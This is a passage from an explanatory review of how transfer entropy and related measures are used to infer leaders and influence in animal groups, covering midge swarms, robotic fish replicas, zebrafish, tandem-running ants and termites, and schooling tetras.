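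A scores higher because it has a longer memory. Its deviations accumulate over many steps, so their variance is more than three times that of B's. B's response to these large deviations is weak but still explains a good deal of B's movement, while A's stronger response to B's small, brief deviations explains less of A's.

Physicists have found the same effect in a system that has no leader. *Directional information transfer between interacting Brownian particles* (2026) describes two interacting particles subject to random thermal motion. When the particles had equal masses, net transfer entropy stayed within statistical noise. When one was two or three times as heavy as the other, there was a clear net transfer from the heavier to the lighter, which grew with the logarithm of the mass ratio. The heavier particle has more inertia, so its motion stays correlated with its past for longer. A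 large, slow animal might likewise appear to lead a small, nimble one only because of its inertia.

Das and Porfiri correct for this with two measures, controlled and fully controlled transfer entropy, which take more of the individuals' histories into account. They build on momentary information transfer, a measure from *Quantifying Causal Coupling Strength* (Runge, Heitzig and colleagues, 2012). The idea is to condition on the source's earlier states as well as the target's past. This leaves only what is new in the source's present state, so older deviations that persist in the source no longer add to its measured influence.

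In the example, conditioning on both animals' previous states in this way gives 0.028 bits from A to B and 0.062 bits from B to A. This now identifies B as the leader, which matches the strengths of influence in the model. Das and Porfiri report that their measures consistently gave the correct dominant direction, whatever the dynamics of the source and the target. They also examined two real-world examples and concluded that researchers should use net transfer entropy cautiously.

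Two animals can also differ in the size of their random disturbances. If A's are twice as large as B's, conditioning on the previous states in this linear example gives 0.107 bits from A to B and 0.016 bits from B to A, so A again appears to lead. The extra conditioning removes the advantage of a long memory but not the advantage of larger disturbances.

Whether the uncorrected result was wrong is also debatable. For a deviation of a given size, B pulls A more strongly than A pulls B, but A's deviations account for more of what B does than B's do for A. The corrected value is better for learning how the animals respond to each other, but someone who wants to know whose movements shaped the pair's path on a particular day might reasonably prefer the uncorrected one.

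One of the fitted zebrafish pairs shows why the choice matters for live animals. The two fish had alignment gains of 5.5 and 31.9, so both responded to each other, but one responded far more strongly. Their own dynamics also differed, with the more responsive fish's turn rate drifting back to its target only half as fast as its partner's. The correction would be hard to apply to a short recording of such a pair. With 20 bins, adding the previous state of both fish raises the number of possible combinations from 8,000 to 3.2 million, but a two-minute recording has only 600 time steps.

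## Groups of three or more: separating direct from indirect influence

In a group of three or more, one animal can influence another through a third. If one animal turns, a neighbour follows it and a third animal follows the neighbour, then the first turn helps to predict the last one, even if the third animal never looks at the first. Two animals can also seem linked because both follow the same leader, one sooner than the other. Lord, Sun and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inference of Causal Information Flow in Collective Animal Behavior* that methods that analyse only two animals at a time therefore tend to find too many links, and that even unlimited data would not remove the false ones.

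### Chains and shared leaders

In this example, three individuals form a chain, and each has two possible states. Individual 1 repeats its previous state 90% of the time. Individual 2 copies individual 1's previous state, and individual 3 copies individual 2's previous state, both with 90% reliability. The table gives transfer entropy in bits at a lag of one step, first for two individuals alone and then with the third individual's present state also known.

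| Direction | Real link | Pair alone | Third individual also known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | yes | 0.333 | 0.317 |
| 2 to 3 | yes | 0.452 | 0.317 |
| 1 to 3 | no | 0.135 | 0 |
| 3 to 2 | no | 0.016 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 1 | no | 0 | 0 |

The pairwise column has two false links, from 1 to 3 and from 3 back to 2. Individual 1 helps to predict 3 because 1 changes slowly, so its present state resembles the earlier state that is now reaching 3 through 2. The small link from 3 to 2 appears because 2 copies 1 imperfectly, so 2's own state is an unreliable guide to what 1 was doing. Individual 3 shows what 2 did a step earlier, which gives a little extra evidence about 1, and therefore about what 2 will copy next.

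A shared leader can cause a larger error, as in the earlier coin game with a hidden third player. Call that player L, and suppose the analyst now has a record of L's flips. F1 copies them after one step and F2 after two, each with 90% reliability. F1's present face and F2's next face are both copies of the same flip. They agree if both copies are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Knowing F1's face therefore reduces the uncertainty about F2's next face from 1 bit to H(0.82), the entropy of a coin that lands one way 82% of the time, which is 0.680 bits. At a lag of one step,

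T(F1 → F2) = 1 − H(0.82) = 0.320 bits

although F1 has no influence on F2. Transfer entropy from L to F2 is zero at this lag, because L's latest flip has not reached F2 yet. The analyst would conclude that L leads F1 and F1 leads F2.

This can also change who appears to lead the group. Suppose there are four late followers like F2, and the analyst sums each individual's net transfer entropy to all the others. L's total is 0.531 bits, all of it to F1. F1's total is 0.749 bits (0.320 to each of the four late followers, minus 0.531 for L), so F1 appears to be the leader. A lag of two steps would correct this, because L then has a net transfer entropy of 0.531 bits to each late follower and F1 has none. In a real group, though, the delays are unknown and may vary from moment to moment.

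### Conditioning on the rest of the group

The usual remedy is conditional transfer entropy, which also takes the past of other individuals as known:

T(source → target | others) = I(target's next state ; source's past | target's past, others' past)

In the shared-leader game, conditioning on L's state two steps before F2's move reduces the false link from 0.320 bits to zero. That state is the flip F2 is about to copy, so F1's imperfect copy of it adds no information. Conditioning instead on L's state one step before F2's move leaves the false link at 0.320 bits, because that flip is unrelated to the one F2 copies.

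Causation entropy is a more general version in which the analyst may condition on any set of individuals, with or without the target itself. Lord and colleagues write it as

C(source → target | Z) = I(target's next state ; source's present state | Z)

where Z is the chosen set. If Z contains the target and some other individuals, this is conditional transfer entropy with one step of history. Despite the name, Lord and colleagues use "causation" only in Granger's sense of improved prediction.

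Conditioning on every other group member is rarely possible because, as Sattari and colleagues stress, the number of probabilities to estimate grows exponentially with the number of individuals. With their six heading bins, ordinary transfer entropy requires a table of 6³ = 216 combinations, and each additional individual multiplies that number by six. In a group of ten, conditioning on all eight individuals outside the pair requires 6¹¹, or about 363 million, combinations.

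Lord and colleagues reduce this burden with the optimal causation entropy algorithm, which looks for the smallest sufficient set. For each target, it first adds the individual with the highest causation entropy, then the one that provides the most information beyond the first, and so on until nobody provides significantly more. For individual 3 in the chain, it would add 2 and then stop, because 1 provides no further information. A second phase removes anyone who provides nothing beyond the others. This is needed because an individual that acts on the target through several intermediaries can at first look more informative than any one of them. If the probabilities are exact and every relevant individual is recorded, the remaining set contains only direct influences.

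### Midge swarms

Lord and colleagues applied the algorithm to *Chironomus riparius*, a non-biting midge that swarms to mate. A midge swarm has little overall pattern, so it is hard to tell by eye which insects, if any, are responding to each other. Three cameras filmed laboratory swarms at 100 frames per second, and software reconstructed each insect's path in three dimensions. From 126 swarming events, the researchers kept stretches longer than one second in which the same five or more insects stayed in view.

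They analysed acceleration because it depended less on its own past than position or velocity did. They chose a lag of 0.05 seconds because midges tend to fly straight for up to 0.1 seconds before suddenly accelerating. Expecting influence to change quickly, they ran the algorithm separately on one-second windows (100 frames). A link counted if its causation entropy exceeded 99% of the values from shuffled data.

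On average, each midge responded to two or three others, and this number did not seem to depend on the size of the swarm. Lord and colleagues suggest that a midge pays attention to a roughly constant number of others at a time. The links were brief. In one swarm of five, all the others responded to midge 4 in the first window, but a third of a second later midge 1 had the most links to others. The nearest midge that influenced a given insect was typically farther away than that insect's nearest neighbour. Random errors in the links would also increase this distance, so Lord and colleagues replaced 20% of the nearest-neighbour distances with distances to random midges and compared again. The influential midges were still farther away.

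If this is right, it is a problem for many flocking models in which animals respond only to those close by. But nobody knows the true links in these swarms, and each window contains very little data. Each acceleration has three components, so testing whether a third midge influences a target that already has two links requires estimating probabilities in 15 dimensions from about 100 frames. The algorithm may therefore stop at two or three links because it lacks the data to detect more.

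The frames are not independent either. A midge accelerates about once every 0.1 seconds, so a window covers only about ten accelerations. Shuffling the frames removes this pattern, which can make the shuffled values too low and cause chance links to be accepted as real. Chance links would connect midges at any distance, and if they made up much more than 20% of the total, they could explain the long distances between linked midges. Lord and colleagues checked that the links stayed fairly stable from one window to the next, but those windows overlapped, so even chance links would have persisted.

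A network of direct links is also not enough to establish who leads. Garland and colleagues class causation entropy as a measure of information flow, and they do not consider information flow sufficient evidence of leadership.

### Finding one leader in a simulated group

Identifying a leader may be easier than mapping every link, since false links matter only if they change the ranking. In the chain, individual 1 has the highest total net transfer entropy despite the false links. Basak, Sattari and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of ranking in *An information-theoretic approach to infer the underlying interaction domain among elements*, using simulated particles that align with all neighbours within a fixed distance, the interaction radius. The single leader was only slightly more influential than the rest, since its heading had a weight of 1.05 in its neighbours' averages and every other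 heading had a weight of 1.00.

They scored each particle by its average net transfer entropy to all the others. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen leader scores higher than a randomly chosen follower. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The table shows the best results over 1,000 runs per setting, with an interaction radius of 3.

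| Particles | Accuracy, box of fixed size | Accuracy, fixed density |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 6 | 0.963 | 0.959 |
| 10 | 0.915 | 0.910 |
| 15 | 0.867 | 0.877 |

Basak and colleagues attribute the decline to indirect interactions. Another likely reason is that the leader's direct influence weakens as more particles come within range. The leader supplies about half of the average that sets the follower's heading in a pair, but about a sixth when four other followers are in range.

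Even with a pairwise accuracy of 0.867, the method would often fail to identify the leader of a particular group, because the leader has to outscore all 14 followers. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, this happens in about 46% of groups, compared with 7% for guessing.

These results also depend on using only the moments when two particles were within range of each other. To select these moments, Basak and colleagues set a maximum distance between the particles, which they call the cutoff distance. A simple model shows why the cutoff helps. One individual flips a fair coin, and another copies the result when the two are within range and flips its own coin otherwise. Transfer entropy is 1 bit if the analyst uses only the moments within range, but 0.189 bits if the analyst uses all moments and half are out of range. In the particle simulations, accuracy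 was highest when the cutoff matched the true interaction radius, whatever the size of the group.

With real animals the radius is unknown, so Basak, Sattari and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer entropy dependent on distance among agents*, estimate it by increasing the cutoff and finding where average transfer entropy falls most steeply. This works reliably with 50,000 or more time steps but can fail with 12,000 to 25,000. A second method, which uses the overall shape of the curve around that point, worked with 12,000 steps at moderate noise but failed with 6,000 when the radius was 3 or more. At the 0.2-second interval of the zebrafish simulations, 12,000 steps would take 40 minutes.

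Animals may also differ in the distance at which they notice others. Sattari, Basak and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring the roles of individuals in collective systems*, describe a simulated pair in which one particle responds up to a distance of 2 and the other up to 4. Between those distances only the second responds, so the first is the leader. Average transfer entropy fell steeply near both distances, and transfer entropy into each particle showed which distance was its own limit.

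The 2024 review recommends the distance cutoff to reduce the number of individuals to condition on. That should make conditioning easier, but conditioning is still necessary because a neighbour within range may be copying someone else. The cutoff also assumes that influence fades with distance. If Lord and colleagues are right about midges, a tight cutoff would discard some real links.

Sattari and colleagues propose avoiding conditioning. They simulated a leader with 1, 3, 7 or 15 followers and calculated synergistic information, the part of transfer entropy that requires knowing both individuals at once. At intermediate noise, the synergistic information from leader to follower shrank as the group grew if the followers also responded to each other, but stayed about the same if they responded only to the leader. Measurements on pairs can therefore provide information about the rest of the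 group. However, a field biologist would need comparable groups of different sizes to see this pattern, and even then could not tell from it which followers responded to each other.

### Leaders who receive less

The leaders in these simulations had more weight than the followers. *Information Transfer in Swarms with Leaders* (Sun, Rossi and colleagues, 2014) simulated covert leaders, whose neighbours treat them like anyone else. Every individual moved away from others that were very close, aligned with those at a medium distance and moved towards those farther off. The leaders, 15% of the swarm, also tended to move right, more strongly where the swarm was sparse.

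Sun and colleagues found that covert leaders stood out more clearly by how little information they received than by how much they sent. As the swarm organised itself from random headings into a moving disk, average transfer entropy into the leaders was markedly lower than into the followers, although nobody could pick out the leaders by eye. This makes sense because part of a covert leader's movement depends on its goal rather than on its neighbours.

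But Sun and colleagues had to know which individuals were leaders before doing the calculation, because they estimated one set of probabilities for leaders and another for followers. Their result shows that the two roles differ, but it does not show that an analyst could have found the leaders without being told. They also conditioned on speed rather than on the movements of other individuals, so their conditional transfer entropy would not remove indirect influence. An animal that ignores the group and has no followers would also receive little information, so receiving little is not unique to leaders.

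### When some individuals have more influences than others

Even when a link between two individuals is real, transfer entropy can misjudge its strength if more influences act on one than on the other. In *Topological features determining the error in the inference of networks*, Goodman and Porfiri (2019) studied a model of policy diffusion, the spread of policies from one government to another, in which each member of the network is in one of two states. They derived a formula for the transfer entropy between any two members when spontaneous changes are rare.

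Transfer entropy recovered the strength of every link when the network changed slowly. With faster changes, the error depended on the difference between the two members' weighted in-degrees (the total strength of the influences each receives). Goodman and Porfiri found an equivalent result in simulations of linked chaotic equations, which suggests that the problem is not specific to their model.

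Suppose a leader turns at random in 10% of steps, and each turn makes a follower turn one step later with probability 0.5. If the follower responds to nobody else and never turns by itself, transfer entropy from the leader is 0.186 bits. If the follower also responds in the same way to three more animals, which turn independently in 10% of steps, transfer entropy from the leader falls to 0.061 bits, although the follower responds to the leader as before. The other animals' turns make the follower less predictable, so the leader's turns explain less of its behavior. Conditioning on those three animals raises the value to 0.140 bits, which is still below the original.

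An animal in the middle of a group probably has more neighbours to respond to than one at the edge. A difference in transfer entropy into the two animals could therefore reflect their positions more than how strongly each responds to a particular leader.

### When nobody recorded the common driver

All these corrections require a record of the individual or event to condition on. A predator, a gust of wind or a distant call can move a whole group without appearing in the animals' tracks. A leader may also be outside the camera's view, so the data include only its followers.

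A group can seem to have a leader when it has none. *Probing Asymmetric Interactions with Time-Separated Mutual Information*, a study of golden shiners, compares this to a race, where the others seem to follow whoever is in front but each runner is heading for the finish line independently. We know this only because we know what a race is. With animals, it is hard to show that those that act later are responding to the first one rather than making the same decision more slowly.

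In the shared-leader game without a record of L, F1 looks like a fair coin, and F2's next face agrees with F1's present face 82% of the time. A pair in which F2 really copies F1 with 82% reliability would produce exactly the same probabilities for every possible sequence of faces. No statistic can therefore distinguish the two cases, and a longer record only makes the analyst more confident in a link that may be false. Surrogate data don't help, because shuffling removes the agreement in both cases and so makes the link look significant in both.

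Researchers can reduce the risk of mistaking a common cause for influence by recording likely common causes, such as light, sound or wind, and conditioning on them. This works only for causes they have thought of, and each one increases the data they need. Otherwise, they have to control one of the animals, or replace it with a machine, and see whether the others still follow.

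## Robots and tandem runs: experiments in which the driver is known

An experimenter can decide whether a robotic partner responds to an animal. In an open loop, the robot follows a preset path whatever the animal does. In a closed loop, it responds to the animal by a rule the experimenter wrote. Experimenters cannot control this with two free-swimming fish. Fish that can see each other may always respond to each other, and separating them can change how they swim.

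Biologists used robots long before anyone calculated transfer entropy from the results. *Inferring Causal Relationships in Zebrafish-Robot Interactions through Transfer Entropy* (Porfiri, 2018) traces the use of robots back to a 1992 study of the honeybee dance. Researchers later used robots to study courting bowerbirds, dogs and many species of fish. Porfiri, whose group in New York ran many of the experiments described here, also wanted to use robots to check transfer entropy, because an experimenter can change a robot's behaviour and see how the animal responds.

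In an open-loop experiment, the fish cannot influence the robot, so a clear net transfer entropy from fish to robot is an error. But the fish may ignore the robot, so a value near zero could mean either that the robot had no influence or that the method failed to detect it.

### Replicas on a preset path

In a 2014 experiment by Porfiri's group, a zebrafish swam in the middle compartment of a tank while a robotic arm moved a painted replica in a figure of eight behind a transparent partition. Over nine trials, transfer entropy was significantly larger from replica to fish than from fish to replica. In ten trials with a second live fish instead of the replica, transfer entropy did not differ significantly between the two directions.

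The average result was right, but in individual trials the transfer entropy from fish to replica could be far from zero. In one trial that Porfiri shows, it was 0.357 bits, compared with 0.638 bits from replica to fish. One likely reason is the short record, which had 150 time steps for 343 possible combinations of positions. Another is the replica's regular path. When the replica was in the middle of the tank, its present position did not show which side it was heading for, but the position of a fish that had been following it could, as in the earlier clock example. Porfiri notes that a longer history should reduce the false value.

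The sampling interval mattered even more. The group had sampled positions every 2 seconds, and checked one randomly chosen trial with other intervals. The sign of net transfer entropy was the same for most intervals above half a second but reversed for shorter ones. The reversed sign could be identified as wrong because the replica was known to be the driver, which would not have been possible with two live fish. Porfiri suspects that the reversal occurred because errors in tracking the fish were correlated with the motion of the fast-moving replica.

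Replicas with preset motion did not always produce a net transfer. When the group gave zebrafish caffeine and showed them a small shoal of replicas, net transfer entropy from replicas to fish was significant only at the two higher doses. In another experiment, with replicas of four sizes, it was significant for those 2 and 3 centimetres long but not for the larger ones. In the other conditions, the fish may have ignored the replicas, or transfer entropy may have missed a weak response, and the open-loop design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

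### A replica that follows the fish

Kim, Ruberto and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop control of zebrafish behaviour in three dimensions using a robotic stimulus*, varied whether a robotic replica responded to a live fish, one axis at a time. The test fish swam in the central compartment of a tank, and the 3-centimetre replica moved behind a transparent panel in a side compartment. On an open-loop axis, the replica repeated the movements of a live fish that had earlier swum in that side compartment. On a closed-loop axis, cameras tracked the test fish and the replica moved to match its position, with a new command every half second. Each condition had ten trials, each with a different test fish and ten minutes of data.

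Kim and colleagues calculated transfer entropy separately for position across the width of the tank and for depth. In the table, a negative t means the average net transfer ran from the partner to the test fish, and a positive t means the reverse.

| Partner of the test fish | Across the tank | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Replica, preset on all axes | t = −2.72, p = 0.012 | t = −2.84, p = 0.010 |
| Replica kept close to the panel, otherwise preset | t = −1.89, p = 0.046 | t = −1.62, p = 0.070 |
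| Replica responding across the tank only | t = 7.12, p < 0.0001 | t = −4.41, p < 0.001 |
| Replica responding in depth only | t = −3.15, p = 0.006 | t = 4.07, p = 0.001 |
| Replica responding on all axes | t = 7.85, p < 0.0001 | t = 3.33, p = 0.004 |
| Second live fish | t = −2.29, p = 0.024 | t = −2.09, p = 0.033 |

In nine of the ten tests with a replica, the net transfer ran in the direction that the experimenters had built in, and in the tenth it was not significant. The most convincing rows are from tests in which the replica responded either across the tank or in depth, but not both. In those tests, the net transfer between the same fish and replica ran in opposite directions for width and depth during the same ten minutes, and both directions were correct. As Porfiri points out, a researcher who recorded such a pair from a single view could misread the interaction.

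These tests concern averages over ten trials. With t = −2.72, the average is 0.86 standard deviations from zero, so if the values are normally distributed, about one trial in five would have the wrong sign. For the replica that responded across the tank, about one trial in eighty would. The open-loop result therefore gives more support for using net transfer entropy to compare groups of trials than for using it to judge a single pair.

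Another check compares the replica with the live fish whose movements it repeated. Only the live fish could respond to the test fish, so transfer entropy from the test fish to its partner should be lower with the preset replica. It was lower both across the tank (p = 0.002) and in depth (p < 0.001). But the replica was also slower than a live fish and received its path in half-second steps, so the ability to respond was not the only difference.

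Making the replica respond to the fish's movement across the tank also raised transfer entropy from the replica to the fish along that axis. Kim and colleagues interpret this as feedback, in which the fish responded more to a replica that responded to it. The fish did spend more time near this replica than near the fully preset one. However, a replica that copies a fish with a delay also shows where the fish has just been, and so which way it is swimming. The calculation used only one step of the fish's own history, which does not show its direction. Some of the increase could therefore appear even if the fish never looked at the replica, although no similar increase appeared for depth. Kim and colleagues could test this by putting an opaque panel between the fish and a replica that follows it. If the fish could not hear or feel the replica either, any transfer entropy from the replica to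 the fish could not come from the fish responding to it.

### Two live fish in the same tank

The result for two live fish is harder to explain. Each could see the other, yet on both axes net transfer ran from the fish in the side compartment to the test fish. The 2014 experiment had found no such asymmetry, and Kim and colleagues do not discuss the difference. They used one-tailed tests, which make sense for a replica because the direction of transfer can be predicted from its programmed motion. For two live fish there was no obvious reason to expect one direction, and two-tailed tests would double the p-values to 0.048 and 0.066.

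Even if the effect is real, the fish in the side compartment may not have been leading. Its compartment was 10 centimetres long, compared with 54 for the test fish, so the two may have moved differently even without influencing each other. Das and Porfiri showed that such differences can bias net transfer entropy. Kim and colleagues had also placed the robot's moving rod in the side compartment, without a replica, so that these trials would look and sound like the others. Both fish could have reacted to the rod, with the nearer one reacting first.

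In the open-loop trials, too, an asymmetry caused by the tank could look like influence from the replica, because the preset replica moved in the same side compartment and repeated the paths of the same live fish. Kim and colleagues compared net transfer entropy with zero, but pairing each test fish with a replica path from a different trial would have shown how much of the asymmetry came from the tank. The reversal in the closed-loop trials is better evidence because the tank stayed the same and only the replica's program changed.

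### Carrying movements between tanks

In *Behavioral Teleporting of Individual Ethograms onto Inanimate Robots*, Karakaya, Macrì and Porfiri (2020) used robots to connect two live zebrafish, one about a third larger than the other. Each fish swam in its own tank with a replica that copied the other fish's movements, usually within 0.2 seconds. The experimenters controlled how one fish could influence the other but did not fix which fish would lead.

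Twelve pairs took part in three conditions. In the first, the two live fish shared a tank. In the second, they swam in separate tanks, each with a replica that copied the other fish's movements and matched its size. In the third, Karakaya and colleagues swapped the replicas' sizes, so that the large fish swam with a large replica that moved like the small fish, and the small fish with a small replica that moved like the large one. They classified each fish's behaviour at every step into one of four states, according to whether its speed and its turn rate were each rising or falling.

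A positive lag in the table means that the small fish changed first.

| Condition | Transfer entropy, small to large | Transfer entropy, large to small | Net | Lag in speed | Lag in turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live pair in one tank | 0.0065 | 0.0059 | 0.0006 (p = 0.009) | 0.073 s (p < 0.001) | 0.077 s (p < 0.001) |
| Replicas of matching size | 0.0064 | 0.0050 | 0.0014 (p < 0.001) | 0.057 s (p < 0.001) | 0.037 s (p = 0.010) |
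| Replicas of swapped size | 0.0066 | 0.0068 | −0.0002 (p = 0.129) | −0.025 s (p = 0.052) | 0.022 s (p = 0.096) |

Transfer entropy from the small fish to the large one exceeded the reverse by about 10% in live pairs and 28% through matching replicas. This asymmetry was modest, so the fish influenced each other considerably.

Karakaya and colleagues tested the net values against 20,000 randomly generated ones instead of zero. This mattered with matching replicas, where the middle 95% of the random values ran from −0.0001 to 0.0006, so chance alone slightly favoured the small fish. The observed value of 0.0014 was well above this range.

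Lagged correlation also indicated that the small fish led in live pairs. With matching replicas, the result was clear only for speed. The lag in turn rate was significant, but it means little because the correlation between the turn rates was no higher than chance (p = 0.422). With swapped sizes, neither lag was significant. The two methods used the same tracks, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the small fish led.

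The replicas do provide evidence against a common cause. In a shared tank, both fish might react to the same noise or shadow, with the small one reacting sooner. But when Karakaya and colleagues put the fish in separate tanks, the asymmetry persisted, and when they changed only the size of the replicas, it disappeared. The effect of a common disturbance should not depend on what the replicas look like. The asymmetry seems to have depended on both how a partner moved and how large it looked, because if size alone had mattered, swapping the replicas should have reversed the asymmetry.

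### A robot in a shoal

In *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal*, Papaspyros, Bonnet and colleagues (2019) put a robotic lure among five zebrafish in a ring-shaped corridor, where a fish can swim only clockwise or counterclockwise. They ran ten half-hour experiments with each of three robot programs, and ten with six live fish and no robot. The "follower" robot headed for the densest part of the shoal. The "despotic" robot always swam clockwise. The "feedback-initiative" robot usually swam in the same direction as its neighbours but sometimes reversed to try to make them turn.

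Papaspyros and colleagues recorded each individual's direction every 0.2 seconds and averaged transfer entropy over all pairs. For comparison with the robot, they picked a fish at random from each experiment with live fish only. Transfer entropy to the other fish was much lower from the despotic robot than from a random fish (p < 0.0001). This was almost inevitable, because the direction of a robot that never turns has no entropy. Neither does the movement of an animal that holds its group back by staying put. Yet the shoal swam clockwise about 65% of the time, which Papaspyros and colleagues take as a sign of the robot's influence.

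Papaspyros and colleagues also measured leadership by counting how often each individual's U-turn led the majority to turn as well. The feedback-initiative robot had the highest success rate in 70% of its experiments, compared with 20% for the follower robot and the roughly 17% expected if all six individuals were equally likely to come first. Transfer entropy did not show this lead. The value from the feedback-initiative robot to the fish did not differ significantly from that of a random fish (p ≈ 0.54), and the value from the fish to the robot was lower (p < 0.05).

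This does not necessarily mean transfer entropy was wrong. The U-turn count covers only moments when an individual tries to change the group's direction, while transfer entropy averages over the whole half hour. The calculation also compared only two individuals at a time, so it could include indirect influence. Papaspyros and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from it.

### Influence without leadership

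Even when a robot clearly influences a fish, the fish may not treat it as a leader. In the three-dimensional experiment, the test fish spent far less time near any replica than near another live fish, and Kim and colleagues conclude that it did not perceive the replica as one of its own kind.

The fish may not have been responding to the replica's appearance. In a 2016 experiment that Porfiri describes, his group replaced the painted replica with a transparent model on the same moving rod. The net transfer was no longer significant, but transfer entropy from the model to the fish was still higher than in surrogate data. Porfiri suggests that the fish saw the water move or heard the model knock against the partitions.

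Fear also produces a net transfer. In 2017 the group moved a replica of a red tiger oscar, a predatory fish, around the centre of a circular arena while a zebrafish swam in the ring outside. The zebrafish avoided the replica, but net transfer entropy still ran from replica to zebrafish, as it had with replicas of zebrafish. There was no significant net transfer with a plain moving rod or a live oscar. Transfer entropy from zebrafish to predator was higher with the live oscar than with the replica, which is consistent with only the live predator being able to react.

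A robot can also change who appears to lead among the animals around it. In *Ecology of fear in highly invasive fish revealed by robots*, researchers exposed mosquitofish and the tadpoles they chase to a robotic predator. The two species influenced each other's use of space without the robot, but when it was present, transfer entropy was significant only from mosquitofish to tadpoles. The tadpoles were keeping away from the mosquitofish, so this result does not mean that the mosquitofish were leading them.

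Transfer entropy can be identical for a fish that turns the same way as a robot and one that consistently turns away. Only the first could be following the robot, so a researcher has to look at the direction of the turns to tell following from avoidance.

### Tandem-running ants and termites

When two ants or termites run in tandem, an observer can see which one leads, because the other follows close behind and taps the leader's body with its antennae. In *Revealing the structure of information flows discriminates similar animal social behaviors*, Valentini, Mizumoto and colleagues (2020) compared 20 runs of the ant *Temnothorax rugatulus* with 17 runs of the termite *Coptotermes formosanus* and 20 of the termite *Reticulitermes speratus*. Each recording lasted 15 minutes.

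They coded the same tracks in two ways. One recorded whether the insect was turning clockwise or counterclockwise, and the other whether it was moving or pausing, with the shortest 10% of steps counted as pauses. They also tried a combined code with three states (pause, clockwise and counterclockwise). For surrogate data, they paired leaders with followers from other runs. The table gives transfer entropy in bits, with the surrogate average in brackets.

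| Species | Behaviour | Leader to follower | Follower to leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T. rugatulus* (ant) | Turning | 0.149 (0.037) | 0.037 (0.037) |
| *T. rugatulus* (ant) | Pausing | 0.006 (0.005) | 0.042 (0.008) |
| *T. rugatulus* (ant) | Combined | 0.266 (0.143) | 0.184 (0.185) |
| *C. formosanus* (termite) | Turning | 0.206 (0.001) | 0.009 (0.001) |
| *C. formosanus* (termite) | Pausing | 0.030 (0.000) | 0.006 (0.000) |
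| *R. speratus* (termite) | Turning | 0.180 (0.000) | 0.003 (0.000) |
| *R. speratus* (termite) | Pausing | 0.023 (0.000) | 0.006 (0.000) |

For turning, net transfer entropy ran from the visible leader to the follower in all three species. For pausing, it ran from leader to follower in both termite species but from follower to leader in the ants.

The ant result is probably correct. When an ant follower loses contact, the leader stops and waits while the follower searches, then moves on once the follower touches it again. In earlier experiments, ant leaders also stopped when experimenters removed the follower. The leader therefore determines where the pair goes, while the follower largely determines when it moves. Valentini and colleagues compare the follower's touch to the acknowledgement a computer sends when it receives a message. They suggest that the pauses give the follower time to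 learn the route.

Termite leaders also stop if someone removes the follower, so termite followers can influence pauses too. Valentini and colleagues attribute the difference to frequency, since termite followers lose contact only occasionally, by accident, and transfer entropy averages over the whole run. Transfer entropy from termite follower to leader was small but still significantly above the surrogates. The coding may also contribute, because it counts the shortest 10% of steps as pauses in every species, and some termite "pauses" may just be slow steps. However, the direction stayed the same when Valentini and colleagues varied the threshold from 5% to 15%.

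With the combined code, transfer entropy from the ant follower to the leader was no higher than in the surrogate data, while transfer entropy from leader to follower was clearly higher. A researcher who used only this code would have found the visible leader but missed the follower's control over the pauses.

The time scales also differed between the ants and the termites. For each species, Valentini and colleagues tried 900 combinations of sampling interval and history length, and used the one that gave the largest net transfer in either direction. For turning, they used an interval of 1.5 seconds with nine steps of history in the ants, and 0.4 to 0.5 seconds with one or two steps in the termites. For pausing, they used about one second with 13 steps in the ants, and less than half a second with one step in the termites. Choosing the largest value exaggerates the net transfer, but they report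 that the results were robust to these settings. The ants' interval for turning was the longest they tried, so a longer one might have given a larger value.

The surrogate values for ant turning are high because the history is long. Nine steps with two possible turns each give 512 possible histories. With that many histories and roughly 12,000 time steps across all the ant runs, Kirkley's approximation predicts an upward error of about 0.03 bits, close to the surrogate average of 0.037 bits.

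Valentini and colleagues also used local transfer entropy to see how the roles changed with distance. When two ants were within about two body lengths of each other, the leader's turns were the most informative. As the gap widened, the follower became more informative and predicted the leader's pauses. In the termites, the leader was more informative at every distance.

A common cause could explain part of the ant result for turning. The ants ran through a corridor with alternating left and right bends, which the leader reached first. The follower would have turned at the same bends a moment later even if it had ignored the leader. Surrogate pairs from different runs do not remove this effect, because those ants reached the bends at different times. But the bends are unlikely to account for the whole result, because the corridor had only five barriers and transfer entropy had the same direction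 in termites, which ran in an open dish.

The species also differ in what their leaders know. *Informational architecture across non-living and living collectives* explains that an ant leader knows of a possible nest site and guides the follower there, whereas a termite leader is still searching and the pair run in tandem to stay together. Transfer entropy for turning went from leader to follower in both species, so its direction did not show whether the leader knew the way.

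## Fish schools swimming freely

Analysts can check transfer entropy against a robot's program or an ant's place in a tandem run, but for a school of fish swimming freely they have only the order in which the fish move. Crosato, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish*, used transfer entropy to follow individual turns through such a school.

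### Collective U-turns

Experimenters put groups of five rummy-nose tetras, small freshwater fish that school tightly, in a ring-shaped corridor 10 centimetres wide. The fish could swim only clockwise or anticlockwise. Now and then one turned round and the rest did the same. Ten one-hour trials produced 455 collective U-turns. The experimenters did nothing to trigger the turns, and they shielded the tank from vibrations and hung curtains around it.

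For each of the 20 ordered pairs in a group, Crosato and colleagues predicted how much the target fish would change its heading from one video frame to the next. The source variable was the angle between the two fish's headings a moment earlier. They used three steps of history for both variables and tried lags from 0.02 to 1 second. Average transfer entropy was highest at a lag of 0.12 seconds, which they suggest may reflect a fish's minimum reaction time.

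They pooled all pairs and trials to estimate the probabilities, so they fitted the same rule to a fish that follows readily and to one that hardly follows at all. Pooling gave them more than nine million recorded positions. They also assumed Gaussian distributions, which makes their measure equivalent to Granger causality, so it captures only linear responses.

### Transfer entropy at a single moment

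The formula for local transfer entropy, the value at a single moment, is

local transfer entropy = log₂ [ p(target's next state | target's past, source's past) / p(target's next state | target's past) ]

The formula compares two predictions of what the target did next, one made with the source's past and one without it. The value is positive if the source's past made the actual outcome look more likely, and negative if it made that outcome look less likely. Crosato and colleagues call the source informative in the first case and misinformative in the second.

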